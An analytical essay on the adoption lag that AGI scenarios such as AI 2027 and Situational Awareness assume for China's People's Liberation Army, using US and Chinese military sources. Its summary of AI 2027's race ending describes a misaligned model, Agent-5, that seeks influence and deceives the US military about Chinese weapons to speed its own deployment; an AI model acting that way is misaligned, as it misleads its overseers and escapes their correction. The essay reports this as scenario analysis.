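# How Fast AGI Scenarios Assume China's Military Will Adopt Advanced AI

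## What is the People's Liberation Army, and what counts as adopting AI?

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) is China's military. Founded in 1927, it serves the Chinese Communist Party, not the Chinese state. It matters to AI forecasting because several scenarios predict that by the late 2020s there will be artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. These scenarios have to assume, explicitly or implicitly, how long the PLA would take to turn a leading AI model into military power. Judging that assumption requires knowing how the PLA works and what it would have to do to count as having adopted AI.

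### Who commands the PLA

The Party runs the PLA through the Central Military Commission (CMC). Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary and China's president, chairs it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2026), the commission had eleven members when Xi came to power and now has one sitting member besides him, after a long run of purges.

Below the CMC, four services (the Army, Navy, Air Force and Rocket Force) recruit, train and equip troops, and regional theater commands lead them in combat. The Eastern Theater Command, for instance, handles operations against Taiwan and in the East China Sea. The US Department of Defense's annual report to Congress, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), lists three group armies, two air force bases, nine naval flotillas and a Rocket Force base among the units in the command's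 area. Much of China's conventional missile force is also based there, but the CMC decides whether the theater commander can use it.

Four smaller "arms" support the rest of the PLA: the Aerospace Force, the Cyberspace Force, the Information Support Force and the Joint Logistics Support Force. The Information Support Force probably matters most for AI, since it oversees the PLA's network information systems and provides communications for the whole force. It is also very new. In February 2024, Stokes (2024) told a US congressional commission in *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition* that the Strategic Support Force, a different body, appeared to control most of the PLA's money and authority for developing AI. Two months later, China dissolved the Strategic Support Force and put its successors directly under the CMC.

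### Three stages and three dates

Chinese leaders describe military modernization in three stages. Mechanization means fielding modern ships, aircraft and vehicles, such as a new destroyer. Informatization means linking them through networks, so that the destroyer can share its radar picture with aircraft. Intelligentization, the newest stage, means building AI and related technologies into weapons, command and operations, such as software that sorts the radar picture and proposes a target. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) explain this order in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a study from the US research institute RAND. Modern weapons generate large amounts of data, networks collect it, and eventually there is too much to manage without AI.

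*China's 2027 Goal Marks the PLA's Centennial, Not an Expedited Military Modernization* (Hart, Glaser and Funaiole, 2021) traces the official timetable to 1997, when Jiang Zemin set out three steps ending in the middle of the 21st century. His successors kept the three steps but changed their content. Xi's 2017 version called for mechanization and major progress on informatization by 2020, basic completion of military modernization by 2035, and a "world-class" military by mid-century, which in practice means 2049, the centenary of the People's Republic. In 2020 the PLA declared the first step complete. The next goal was then 2035, so the Party added one for 2027, the PLA's centenary.

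Some journalists and politicians took this to mean that China had moved its 2035 deadline forward to 2027. Hart and colleagues found no support for that in authoritative Chinese sources, which left the 2035 and mid-century goals unchanged. The part of the 2027 goal that concerns AI is for the PLA to "accelerate the integrated development of mechanization, informatization and intelligentization". Stokes points out that the PLA is therefore to work on all three stages at once instead of finishing one before starting the next. The Department of Defense also links 2027 to the ability to win a war over Taiwan, which is a separate matter from any link to AGI.

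None of these goals sets a measurable level of AI use. An army can "accelerate" by doing slightly more than it did last year. Bresnick (2024), in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, notes that the PLA has published no official guidance on its concepts for intelligentized warfare and deliberately keeps the term's definition vague. The Department of Defense reports that China has not revealed significant requirements of the 2027 goal. The dates are good evidence that the leadership cares about military AI, but they are almost no help in forecasting when the PLA will be using it.

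### Adoption as a chain

A military has adopted an AI system when it uses the system routinely and that use makes a real difference. First it has to get access to a model, buy it or a product built on it, try it out, connect it to military data and perhaps weapons, train people to use it, and write doctrine for it. The order can vary (an officer can try out a free model that nobody bought). A headline about the PLA "adopting" AI could refer to any of these steps, and some take years more work than others.

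One hypothetical example is a language model that summarizes intelligence reports for the staff of a theater command. Chinese military authors and foreign analysts have described the obstacles it would face.

The PLA can apparently get advanced AI models easily, though hardware can be an obstacle. The Department of Defense judged that Chinese companies and universities narrowed the gap with the leading US language models during 2024. When a developer releases an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, a military unit can run it without asking permission. China also has a policy of military-civil fusion, which aims to make civilian firms, universities and technology serve the military, and vice versa. In AI, according to the Department of Defense, the policy works through conferences, research funding, industry associations, state laboratories and industrial parks.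 Stokes cautions that its scope remains ambiguous in practice. A staff that handles secret reports will presumably want to run the model on its own machines, and China was still behind the West in the most advanced AI chips through 2024.

Then somebody has to buy a working product. A model alone lacks information about which reports the staff receives, who may read them and what a useful summary looks like, so a firm has to build software around it. Bresnick read 130 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 and concentrated on the 59 that discussed barriers to military AI. According to some of these articles, the PLA keeps poor track of its data and does not make it visible to defense suppliers. A firm in that position is bidding to process files that it has never seen and that the PLA may not be able to list.

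If the firm delivers anyway, the staff might test the model on last year's reports and compare the results with summaries that human analysts wrote. Writers in Bresnick's sample worry about weak military standards, weak testing practices and the test material. China last fought a war in the 1970s, and much of its data comes from exercises that lack the scale and intensity of combat. A model could therefore do well on tidy exercise reports and badly on the contradictory, partly faked reports that a war produces. Wang and colleagues found that PLA researchers also worry about hallucinations, the false statements that language models produce in fluent prose. Even one hallucination, such as an invented ship, could make a summary worse than having none.

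Connecting AI to live data looks like one of the hardest steps. According to Bresnick, experts at the Dalian Naval Academy wrote that some military data exists on paper and that units seldom digitize it. Other authors describe how hard it is to share data across services and systems. If a summarizer can read the Air Force's reports but not the Navy's, the theater commander gets only the Air Force's view of the battle. These complaints are now four to six years old, and the PLA may have fixed some of the problems since. The standard is also higher if the output feeds a weapon instead of a briefing, because a mistake can do more harm than wasting an hour of an analyst's time.

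The next step is training the people who use AI. Liu Kui of the Nanjing Army Command College, whom Wang and colleagues cite, argues that a model cannot take responsibility, so its users have to ask suitable questions, know its limits and settle who is accountable. The PLA has long doubted its officers' more basic skills. It uses the phrase "five incapables" to describe officers who struggle with tasks such as judging a situation or understanding what their superiors intend.

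Doctrine also changes slowly. The PLA issues it in generations, and the Department of Defense dates the last two to 1999 and 2020. PLA leaders have complained that this system does not let them update doctrine continuously as they learn. A staff can use a summarizer without waiting for new doctrine, but if each headquarters makes up its own rules for when to trust the summaries, the result is a collection of local experiments.

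A command can use an AI summarizer every day and be no better off. Officers may distrust a summary because they cannot see how the model produced it, and keep reading the full reports. They may also trust it too much. PLA writers warn of "information cocoons", in which users overlook whatever the system leaves out. Using the summarizer would count as adoption only if it got a correct warning to the commander sooner or freed analysts for work that improves decisions.

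Not every use faces all of this. Stokes expected the PLA to begin relatively early with logistics and with predictive maintenance (software that estimates when a part will fail), because civilian firms already do much the same. He expected it to hesitate longest over AI for strategic and political decisions. A single figure for how long the PLA takes to adopt AI therefore leaves out wide differences between uses.

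### Capability lag and adoption lag

Arguments about Chinese military AI involve two delays that are easy to confuse. The capability lag is how many months or years China's best available AI is behind the world's best. The adoption lag is the time between a model becoming available in a country and that country's military using it routinely with real effect.

The adoption lag could be long even if the capability lag is short, because the quality of Chinese models mostly affects the access step, in which the PLA obtains a capable model. The later steps depend on records, procurement offices, testing, officers and whether the services will share their files with each other. Even if a Chinese laboratory matched the best US model tomorrow, a naval base with paper records would still have to digitize them.

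Some simple arithmetic helps. Call the capability lag *C*, the PLA's adoption lag *A*(PLA) and the US military's adoption lag *A*(US). If the best model appears first in the United States, the PLA reaches a given military use later than the US military by

*C* + *A*(PLA) − *A*(US).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese AI is half a year behind American AI, and that the PLA takes four years to adopt a new model while the US military takes three. The PLA would then field comparable AI a year and a half after the US military. Closing the capability lag completely would save the PLA six months. Halving its adoption lag would save two years and put it half a year ahead, though with worse models. Because the US military also takes time to adopt AI, a scenario that includes an adoption lag only for China is biased in favor of the US.

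The sum treats the lags as independent, which they may not be. A good enough model could speed up its own adoption by transcribing paper records, writing the connecting software or coaching weak officers. Wang and colleagues think the PLA might use advanced AI to address the shortcomings it sees in its commanders. If AGI resembles what the scenarios describe, this speedup could be large, and past adoption lags would be a poor guide. But it has a limit, because people would still have to decide which service must hand over its data, however capable the model is.

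### What open evidence can show

Nearly everything outsiders know about the PLA's use of AI comes from public material, and each kind of material is evidence about a different part of the chain.

| Evidence | What it can show | Where it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Official speeches | Intent | Leaders set goals too vague to check |
| Military journals | Ideas, and where authors expect trouble | Authors may not know, or may not dare to write, what units really do |
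| Patents | An invention, at most a prototype | Inventors can patent things that no unit ever uses |
| Tenders (public notices asking firms to bid) | Demand, at the start of purchase | The unit may never receive a working product |
| Contract awards | Purchase | The product may sit unused after delivery |
| Parades | Hardware that exists | Organizers choose the display, and spectators cannot see software |
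| Exercises | Trial, some connection to data, training | Planners can script them, and nobody shoots back |

Journals deserve more attention than their place near the top suggests, because their authors sometimes admit to problems. But Wang and colleagues, who reviewed more than 100 articles published between January 2024 and July 2025, warn that journal findings may not match what PLA units do. People affiliated with the PLA wrote only 20 of the 59 articles Bresnick reviewed, and even they may not know about the newest systems or be allowed to discuss them. Because open criticism of the PLA can damage a career, Bresnick treated recommendations as veiled admissions of problems. For example, an author who urges China to develop better sensors is probably unhappy with the current ones. This reading is sensible, but it is an inference. Enthusiasm in military writing is no more reliable as evidence,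 a doubt Takagi (2025) raises in the title of *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*

Contracts are firmer evidence. Stokes cites a study of 343 PLA equipment contracts by researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who found AI purchases in seven areas, from drones and logistics to command and control. These purchases show that the PLA was willing to spend money on AI, but not that any of the products worked. In the same testimony, Stokes called public information about specific AI systems in PLA service "sparse".

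Evidence that the PLA has adopted AI can look stronger than it is. State media promoted the "high degree of intelligentization" of the forces in the Beijing parade on September 3, 2025. Wang and colleagues found that the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, used this to mean uncrewed combat systems, simulations for rehearsing the parade, and AI for registering and monitoring the equipment. Even the uncrewed systems are weak evidence of AI adoption, since a person on the ground may be steering an aircraft that has no pilot on board.

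Exercises provide evidence from furthest along the chain. Wang and colleagues recommend tracking them because, short of war, they are where the PLA can gather realistic data for its models. The Department of Defense reports that AI and uncrewed systems increasingly appear in them. But the intelligence summarizer would be almost impossible to observe in an exercise, because satellites can photograph a drone but not a program on a staff officer's computer. No item in the table can directly show routine use with effect, and Wang and colleagues, writing in 2026, could not determine whether the PLA's AI work was having the effects the PLA hoped for.

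Secrecy and propaganda distort all of this evidence. Authors censor themselves, and censors can then remove whole articles. Parades and anniversary goals are partly meant to impress people at home and abroad, and Hart and colleagues describe the 2027 goal itself as a propaganda tool. Sensitive purchases presumably never reach a public tender. There is no reason to expect exaggeration and concealment to cancel out, since the PLA has motives to exaggerate a system that barely works and to hide one that works well. The lack of public evidence for a system like the summarizer is therefore very weak evidence that the PLA doesn't have one.

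## How quickly do AGI scenarios have the Chinese military adopt advanced AI?

Neither of the two best-known AGI scenarios gives a figure for how long the PLA would take to adopt advanced AI. In *AI 2027* (2025), Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues describe a US-Chinese AI race month by month, so a reader can at least estimate the delay from the dates. Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) has no such timeline for the PLA. Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at every intellectual task) would decide the military balance between countries, but he writes much less about how an army would start using it.

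### A race between laboratories

Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his co-authors based *AI 2027* on trend extrapolation, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They present it as a best guess and one of many possible futures. In the scenario, the fictional companies OpenBrain and DeepCent lead AI development in the US and China, respectively. The story follows a single timeline until October 2027, when OpenBrain has to decide whether to keep using a model that seems to be working against it. It then splits into two endings, one in which OpenBrain keeps racing and one in which it slows down.

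In AI 2027, China starts to take AGI seriously in mid-2026. DeepCent's models are then about six months behind OpenBrain's, and China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power, some of it from smuggled or older chips. The General Secretary, who has so far preferred factories to software companies, begins to nationalize AI research. Companies first have to share their ideas, and over the next year the best researchers join a collective led by DeepCent. The government builds them a closely guarded data center at the Tianwan nuclear power plant and sends more than 80% of new AI chips there.

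In February 2027, Chinese spies and hackers steal the weights (the trained parameters) of OpenBrain's model Agent-2. By August, China is only two months behind, but its AIs speed up progress in AI algorithms by a factor of 10, compared with 25 for the American AIs. In the race ending, China is three months behind by November.

These numbers all describe the capability lag. The PLA hardly appears in the events. A Chinese "cyberforce" helps steal Agent-2, which DeepCent then uses for AI research. Both countries move military assets around Taiwan, and hawks in Beijing urge action against the island because its factories make most American AI chips. In a footnote about the computing power that the collective does not yet control in 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland mention social network recommendations and other uses across the economy, but no military ones. Another footnote says that by August 2027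 about three quarters of China's AI computing power goes to DeepCent. A theater command that wanted to run a good model on its own machines would compete with the national AGI project for chips.

The footnotes to AI 2027 do cover one Chinese adoption lag, DeepCent's own. China's mixed collection of chips makes its training code slow and prone to failure. Agent-2 is good at the work and testing needed to fix this, and within about a month of the theft, the Chinese clusters run almost as smoothly as the American ones. AI 2027 evidently assumes that a strong model can shorten its own adoption. A data center is a much easier case than a naval base with paper records, though, because one organization controls the data center, everything in it is already digital, and a failed run mostly wastes time.

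### Procurement delays on the American side only

The US military does have an adoption lag. In late 2026 the Department of Defense starts buying more from OpenBrain for cyber operations, data analysis and research, but "integration is slow due to the bureaucracy and DOD procurement process". It is slow even though Kokotajlo and Lifland specify an Other Transaction Authority contract, a type that avoids many of the ordinary procurement rules, with a high-priority rating. In August 2027 the President wonders whether it is safe to connect AI to military command-and-control networks. According to a footnote, nobody has done this yet with the latest models, though the military has tried older ones for data analysis and surveillance.

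There is no comparable description of delays in China, such as a procurement office in Beijing holding up adoption or a Chinese unit trying out an older model while it waits for a better one. Taken literally, this would mean that the PLA has no adoption lag. If the capability lag were two months, the Chinese adoption lag zero and the American one (say) a year, then by the formula from the previous section, *C* + *A*(PLA) − *A*(US), the PLA would have comparable AI ten months before the US military.

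This is probably unintentional. AI 2027 describes American institutions in far more detail than Chinese ones, down to the composition of the small group that knows about Agent-2, and PLA procurement was probably one of many Chinese details it left out. The omission still matters to the plot. In August 2027, leaders in Washington and Beijing conclude that "small differences in AI capabilities today mean critical gaps in military capability tomorrow", which follows only if the two militaries take about equally long to adopt a new model.

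The same assumption explains China's level of fear. In November 2027, when DeepCent is three months behind, the General Secretary offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a pause, partly because he understands that sufficiently advanced American AI could bring down his government. American defense officials have already asked whether a six-month lead in AI might leave an opponent "blind and defenseless". These fears make sense if a military can use a new model within weeks of getting it, but a year earlier the Pentagon could not integrate an older model quickly even with a priority contract.

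### One sentence about Beijing

In the race ending, OpenBrain starts using its new model, Agent-5, internally in November 2027. By December, American military leaders can talk to it directly, and copies that handle classified information run on separate, extra-secure machines. Agent-5 is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its makers did not intend, and it seeks more influence. In 2028 it persuades the US military that China is using DeepCent's models to build new drones, robots, missiles and interceptors and to prepare for an AI-assisted nuclear first strike. The generals overcome their discomfort with taking humans out of the loop and speed up Agent-5's deployment.

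*AI 2027* describes China's side in a single sentence: "In Beijing, the Chinese AIs are making the same argument." The American and Chinese governments then set up special economic zones, where AIs plan new factories and officials waive the usual red tape. By the end of 2028, the zones produce a million robots a month. Most of the new capacity is used to expand production further, and some is used to make weapons. In 2029, both countries have swarms of insect-sized drones that can poison infantry, bird-sized drones that hunt the insect-sized ones, and new intercontinental missiles. They then agree to stop the buildup on terms proposed by their AIs.

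These dates give a rough adoption lag. DeepCent-2, the Chinese counterpart of Agent-5, is mildly superhuman in early 2028, and China is heavily armed in 2029. The PLA therefore takes one to two years to go from a superhuman model to a new arsenal. The American figure, counted from November 2027, is about the same. Because the scenario gives no exact month for either arsenal, it is unclear whether the PLA makes up the few months by which DeepCent trails. At most, the dates suggest that *A*(PLA) and *A*(US) are about equal and cancel out, so that China is behind on the battlefield by roughly its capability lag.

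Agent-5's warning about Chinese weapons is poor evidence of what the PLA is doing in 2028, because Agent-5 deceives the Americans when it suits its plans. The account of the 2029 arsenals is more reliable because it comes from the narrator. AI 2027 does not cover the period in between, including whether Chinese commanders also hesitate to take humans out of the loop, or whether the Party would allow them to remove humans.

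A footnote by Kokotajlo and Lifland lists what Agent-5 could do for the American military. Undersea drones, perhaps a few thousand of them, could follow enemy nuclear submarines. Spies could smuggle in small attack drones that need no radio signal and launch them at data centers and bases. Agent-5 could also read the data that close to a million people in US intelligence now process, and it could serve in command and control, having proved itself the best American strategist in every wargame. The intelligence work resembles the summarizer in the previous section on a vast scale and needs no weapons factory, while the undersea drones would need one. A PLA with AI as good as Agent-5 might therefore do well at one of these tasks and badly at the other, a difference that would not show up in equal overall lags.

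AI 2027 explains this speed by the abilities of the AI itself. The Pentagon stops being slow because Agent-5 argues better than any official and has a record of good advice, and factory workers follow its instructions through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. A superintelligence in China could presumably do the same, so it is reasonable to assume by default that both militaries adopt AI with the same lag. But this assumes that advice and persuasion can solve the PLA's problems. They probably can solve some. The writers Bresnick studied complained that the services do not share data, and an AI advising the General Secretary could persuade him to order them to. It is less clear that the units would obey quickly, or that a leader whose purges have left only one other member on his military commission would trust an adviser he cannot inspect.

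### Does China get an edge in building?

In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain shuts down the suspect model and goes back to a weaker one whose reasoning people can read, so the US loses its lead. By December 2027, the two countries have AIs of similar capability. The US government has meanwhile given OpenBrain most of its American rivals' computing power, leaving it with five times as much as China's DeepCent, and the US slowly regains a lead. In February 2028, American AI speeds up research 200-fold and Chinese AI 150-fold, while American sabotage slows China's progress by 40%.

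At that point the American model, Safer-3, sets out options for the President. It predicts that China will gain an overwhelming advantage if the US restricts its AIs while China deploys its own aggressively in the military and the economy. This is the closest the scenario comes to imagining a PLA that adopts AI faster than the US military. But China would get ahead here because the US held back, not because of the authoritarian speed advantage, the claim that one-party rule lets China move AI into military use faster than a democracy can. The President chooses to race, DeepCent-1 gives similar advice in Beijing, and both governments announce special economic zones.

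By June 2028, China's leaders have integrated their AIs into the military, despite not fully trusting them at first. This happens about half a year after those AIs caught up with the American ones. The scenario's only explanation for this speed is that the AIs are superhumanly persuasive and have had time to prove their worth. Adoption within months would be remarkably fast for a military whose own officers say it has trouble listing its data. In the United States, the Pentagon gets first claim on the new robots, many of which are drones and missiles, but the scenario again makes neither military better than the other at absorbing them.

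Neither ending of AI 2027 gives China an edge in building weapons or robots. This is odd, because the scenario identifies physical production as the bottleneck in February 2028. AIs design robots at superhuman speed, but somebody still has to buy equipment, assemble it and move the finished machines. AI 2027 bases its estimate of American robot output on the car industry. The US makes about a million cars a month, so converting a tenth of its car factories might yield 100,000 robots a month. The scenario gives no such estimate for China, which makes more cars than any other country. To show that a factory can produce its own weight in goods within a year, Kokotajlo and Lifland cite Tesla's plant in Shanghai, which makes 750,000 vehicles a year.

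Drones need motors, batteries and assembly lines as well as intelligence, so a country with more factories might arm faster even with slightly worse AI. One possible reply is that better AI would make up for fewer factories by designing better weapons and organizing production lines more efficiently, but the paper does not make this argument, and the size of the effect is unknown. A manufacturing edge would also shorten only part of the PLA's adoption lag, because a brigade that got its drones sooner would still have to learn to use them alongside the Navy.

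### Being first versus being armed

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner gives China an advantage in building. He estimates that China added about as much electricity capacity in the decade before he wrote as the whole US has, and he thinks electricity and construction will limit the largest AI data centers more than chips will. He estimates that Chinese AI chips were then two to three times worse per dollar than equivalent Nvidia chips, but considers that good enough. He ranks the best Chinese models of mid-2024 no higher than those of second-tier US laboratories. He thinks China could still catch up by outbuilding the US and stealing American algorithms, or by stealing the weights of a finished AGI.

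Aschenbrenner also argues that a China with a stolen automated AI researcher might reach superintelligence first if it took less care than the US, skipping sensible precautions as well as needless regulation. The delays it would avoid occur inside a laboratory, between one model and the next, rather than in the PLA's adoption of AI. In the formula, *C* would shrink and might turn negative, while *A*(PLA) would stay the same.

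Aschenbrenner's chapter on the race with China contains no estimate of *A*(PLA). He considers that the Chinese government might be incompetent, or might stifle AI with regulation because it sees a threat to the Party, but he advises against counting on either. He also observes that robot soldiers would obey a dictator perfectly and so remove the danger of a coup. He uses this point to warn of permanent dictatorship, though it could also be a reason for the Party to bring AI into the PLA quickly.

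Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to argue that superintelligence would be militarily decisive. The US-led coalition and Iraq had similar numbers of troops and tanks, but the ground war lasted only 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He attributes this to the coalition's technological lead of 20 to 30 years. He reasons that superintelligence might compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could matter as much as the coalition's did.

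The comparison leaves out adoption. The coalition's lead was in weapons already in service, with crews who knew how to operate them. A lead in superintelligence is a lead in models, and it becomes an equal lead on the battlefield only if both armies adopt new models equally fast.

Another of Aschenbrenner's arguments would make this objection irrelevant. He thinks that if AI improves very rapidly from human level to far beyond it, a lead of months might decide the contest. Having the first superintelligences could be enough to win "even before being broadly deployed". He suggests that they might shut down a rival's military by hacking, threaten its leaders with a limited swarm of drones, or design new biological weapons. The war would then be over before either military had reorganized, so the PLA's poor data and weak officers would hardly matter, and neither would the Pentagon's procurement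 rules.

Aschenbrenner's examples differ in how much military adoption they require. Hacking requires little, because a small cyber unit could run the AI from a data center without any theater command changing how it works. Somebody would still have to authorize the attack, and the AI would need a way into networks that the defender may have cut off from the internet. In *AI 2027*, the American cyberattacks of early 2027 do little immediate damage to DeepCent because its networks are cut off in this way, though the attackers do not yet have a superintelligence. Even a limited drone swarm would have to be manufactured and would need a way to reach its targets. Aschenbrenner qualifies the whole argument with "perhaps" and concedes that unknown frictions could slow things down. The possibility is worth taking seriously, especially for hacking, but it depends on a much faster jump in AI capability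 than his Gulf War comparison requires.

### Sabotage and treaties

The PLA's adoption lag matters less for a different reason in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 report by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. They argue that a state trying to dominate through AI must expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt, and that this threat could deter it, much as the threat of retaliation deters nuclear powers. Kokotajlo and Lifland point to this reasoning in the slowdown ending, where China considers war in December 2027 because it fears an insurmountable American lead.

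China would not need advanced AI to launch a missile strike on a data center or blockade Taiwan, since it would use the forces it already has. The PLA could therefore still threaten the leader in the AI race even if it adopted AI slowly. Slow adoption might even give China more reason to act early, since its position would worsen with every month that the US military absorbed better AI.

The team behind *AI 2027* has since proposed a treaty. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who wrote much of the scenario's prose, describes a future in which the US government wants to slow down but does not dare to do so alone, because its analysts insist that China would continue its research and gain a dangerous strategic advantage. A wise president then proposes a joint regulatory regime, and China agrees. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan would let companies in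 several countries scale up slowly under a "verified slowdown". Larsen told Axios that development might then take perhaps a decade instead of a year.

Like the warnings of August 2027, the analysts' warning in Plan A assumes that the PLA could put Chinese research to use. Adoption lags would be more visible on a decade-long timetable. An army that needs four years to adopt a model misses the whole transition if superintelligence comes a year after AGI. Over ten years, both armies could adopt several generations of AI, and the better adopter could pull ahead with models no better than its rival's.

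The table compares what each scenario or proposal assumes. An "implied" lag is one that a reader can work out from dates in the story.

| Scenario or proposal | How far Chinese AI trails | PLA's adoption lag | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, up to October 2027 | Six months in mid-2026, two from August 2027 | Absent | None for China; bureaucracy and procurement slow the Pentagon |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Three months in November 2027 | Implied: one to two years to a new arsenal, about the same as in the US | AIs persuade leaders and run factories; governments waive red tape |
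| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | About zero in December 2027, then a growing US lead | Implied: about half a year to integration | AIs win the leaders' trust |
| *Situational Awareness* | Second-tier models in 2024, but China could catch up or overtake | Absent | The first superintelligences might be decisive before wide deployment |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | The argument needs no fixed figure | The argument does not depend on one | Rivals can sabotage AI projects |
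| Plan A | Close enough for China to gain if the US slows down alone | The proposal does not depend on one | Both countries slow down under verification |

### Criticism and the authors' own grading

Some critics reject the premise of a race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how the idea that the US and China are racing to build AGI came to shape American policy, and links it to a group of technology leaders, investors and foundations. Its list includes Eric Schmidt, RAND and Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. This connection is a reason to read the two institutions' work on China with some care, but it doesn't show that they exaggerate the PLA's capabilities, since they also produced Bresnick's list of obstacles and the study by Wang and colleagues.

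The criticism fits Aschenbrenner better than it fits Kokotajlo and his co-authors. Aschenbrenner wants the US to win and thinks a treaty would be unstable. In *AI 2027*, China joins the race late and seeks an arms control treaty in August 2027, but the US rebuffs it. A better objection to the scenario is that China's government acts almost as one person. Companies comply when it decides to nationalize AI, and the weapons are there a year after it decides to arm.

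Chinese news coverage did little to fill this gap. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report*, a survey that concentrates on April 4 to 7, 2025, found that many Chinese-language reports left out China, DeepCent and the race. Those reports could not correct the picture of the PLA because they did not include it.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), published on the AI Futures Project's blog in February 2026, found that quantitative measures of AI progress were advancing at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Stretching the timetable by that ratio from April 2025 moves superintelligence from December 2027 to the middle of 2029, and the arsenals of 2029 into the early 2030s. This estimate is crude because AI speeds up AI research in the story, so an early delay need not carry through in proportion. The AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario,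 had also warned that 2027 was only its single most likely year, with median forecasts somewhat later, and that its forecast was much less grounded beyond 2026. All of the Chinese military's adoption of AI in the scenario happens after 2026.

The grading could not test the scenario's assumptions about the PLA, since the predictions for 2025 do not cover it and China's big push begins only in mid-2026. If AI progress were slower, digitizing records and retraining officers would not take proportionally longer, so the PLA would have more time to prepare before superintelligence arrived.

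## Is the Chinese military preparing for AGI?

In *AI 2027*, China's General Secretary begins to take AGI seriously and to nationalize AI research in mid-2026. That date has passed, so we can compare the scenario with what Chinese leaders and officers said around that time. Some officers have clearly thought about AGI, but most of what they publish concerns more ordinary goals, such as processing battlefield data faster and putting better software into drones.

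### An essay on AGI and war

The clearest exception is *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (Rong and Hu, 2025), published in January 2025 in the *PLA Daily*, the military's official newspaper. It rejects the view that AI can only improve existing weapons and argues that AGI would be far more disruptive, above all because it would speed up science and technology. Aschenbrenner's case for the military importance of superintelligence starts from the same idea.

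Much of Rong and Hu's essay is about the dangers of AGI. They write that AGI could reduce miscalculation, but because it is opaque and people have no experience with it, it would also create a new "artificial intelligence fog". Accurate predictions could make leaders overconfident and tempt them to gamble. If AGI favors the attacker, the best defense may be to strike first. Rong and Hu also see a dilemma in deterrence, because AGI deters much less without the authority to fire weapons, but giving it that authority lets it decide who lives and dies. They cite Geoffrey Hinton's doubt that a less intelligent being can control a more intelligent one, and an experiment in which language models launched nuclear attacks in simulated crises.

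Two of their claims are relevant to adoption speed. They write that AGI is easy to integrate with weapons and has a low threshold for use, unlike nuclear, biological and chemical technology. They also think it very likely that armies will send immature AGI weapons into battle because some countries will be behind others. The first claim is hard to reconcile with the obstacles that Bresnick found in Chinese journals. An army could need years to connect AGI to its data, even though AGI may well be easier to use than a nuclear bomb.

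Hu and his co-author work at the College of Joint Operations of China's National Defense University, which answers directly to the Central Military Commission and trains the PLA's most senior commanders. Hu held the rank of major general and was chief designer of the PLA's first large-scale computer wargame. Xi Jinping signed the order giving him a military merit citation. The essay's English translator, who published the text with a commentary on the forum LessWrong, concludes that Hu's treatment of AGI "is not futurism".

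That is fair as a description of Hu, but it is weak evidence about policy. The newspaper's editors check articles for alignment with Party and military positions, so the essay shows which opinions a senior officer may publish. It ran on page 7, in a forum for military theory, and Takagi counted about 370 articles on military theory in the newspaper in 2023 alone. Rong and Hu give no date for AGI and propose no budget or program. They advise readers to study AGI, strengthen oversight and guard against a surprise attack by an adversary that has AGI. In an afterword, the editor Ye Chaoyang is more skeptical about timing, writing that people who believe they have covered 90% of the road to general AI keep finding that they have barely covered 10%.

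The translator found no visible follow-up to the essay in later PLA writing, which turned to procurement, DeepSeek and command networks. In a parallel American case two months before the essay, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission advised Congress to fund an AGI program modeled on the Manhattan Project. That advice was official and went much further than anything Rong and Hu propose, but it did not mean that Washington had such a program.

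### Xi's instruction of July 2026

Xi's own statements are stronger evidence. On July 30, 2026, he presided over a study session of the Politburo, the Party's top policymaking body, on modernizing the armed forces. According to *Xi stresses political guidance, innovation in military modernization* (2026), by China's state news agency Xinhua, he called for more military use of "unmanned intelligent technologies" and better network information systems to "gradually establish an intelligent military system". The article's English text contains neither "AGI" nor "artificial intelligence".

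The phrase "intelligent military system" apparently refers to a network that connects commanders, weapons, AI models, data and communications, which is how the South Korean newspaper *Segye Ilbo* explains it in *中 연구진 “중국 군사용 AI, 외국에 비해 성능 크게 떨어져”* (2026), a report on the weaknesses of Chinese military AI. Xi had asked for something similar on a smaller scale in July 2024. *Xi Jinping calls for hi-tech ‘smart system’ to boost China’s border defence*, by Amber Wang in the *South China Morning Post*, reports that he told another Politburo study session to deploy a "smart system" for border defense. The 2026 instruction looks like the next step in a long program, and "gradually" is an odd word for Xi to choose if he expects AGI to decide the military balance within two years.

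Foreign news reports emphasized different parts of the speech. Reuters' *China's Xi urges deeper anti-graft fight in military, Xinhua reports* (2026) led with corruption, while TASS's *China to step up unmanned technologies use in army* (2026) led with drones and other unmanned technology. Xinhua's summary covers both, along with Party leadership, realistic testing and closer supervision of major projects.

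In *AI 2027*, the General Secretary reorganizes China's whole AI industry. Nothing in Xi's published instruction resembles that, though a short public summary cannot rule out a secret AGI project.

### What officers want from AI

In August 2026, Bloomberg reported on two articles in *China Military Science*, a leading Chinese military journal. InternetUA's *Китайські військові теоретики окреслили роль ШІ у війнах майбутнього* (2026) summarizes that report in Ukrainian. In the first article, Major General Zhu, who heads a PLA engineering university, wants the PLA to collect vast amounts of battlefield data and map the situation in real time. Algorithms would then work out the best plans, and AI would automate decisions as events unfold. In the second, researchers from Zhu's university and the National University of Defense Technology propose a more modest role for algorithms, which would help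 commanders process information and draw up their own plans.

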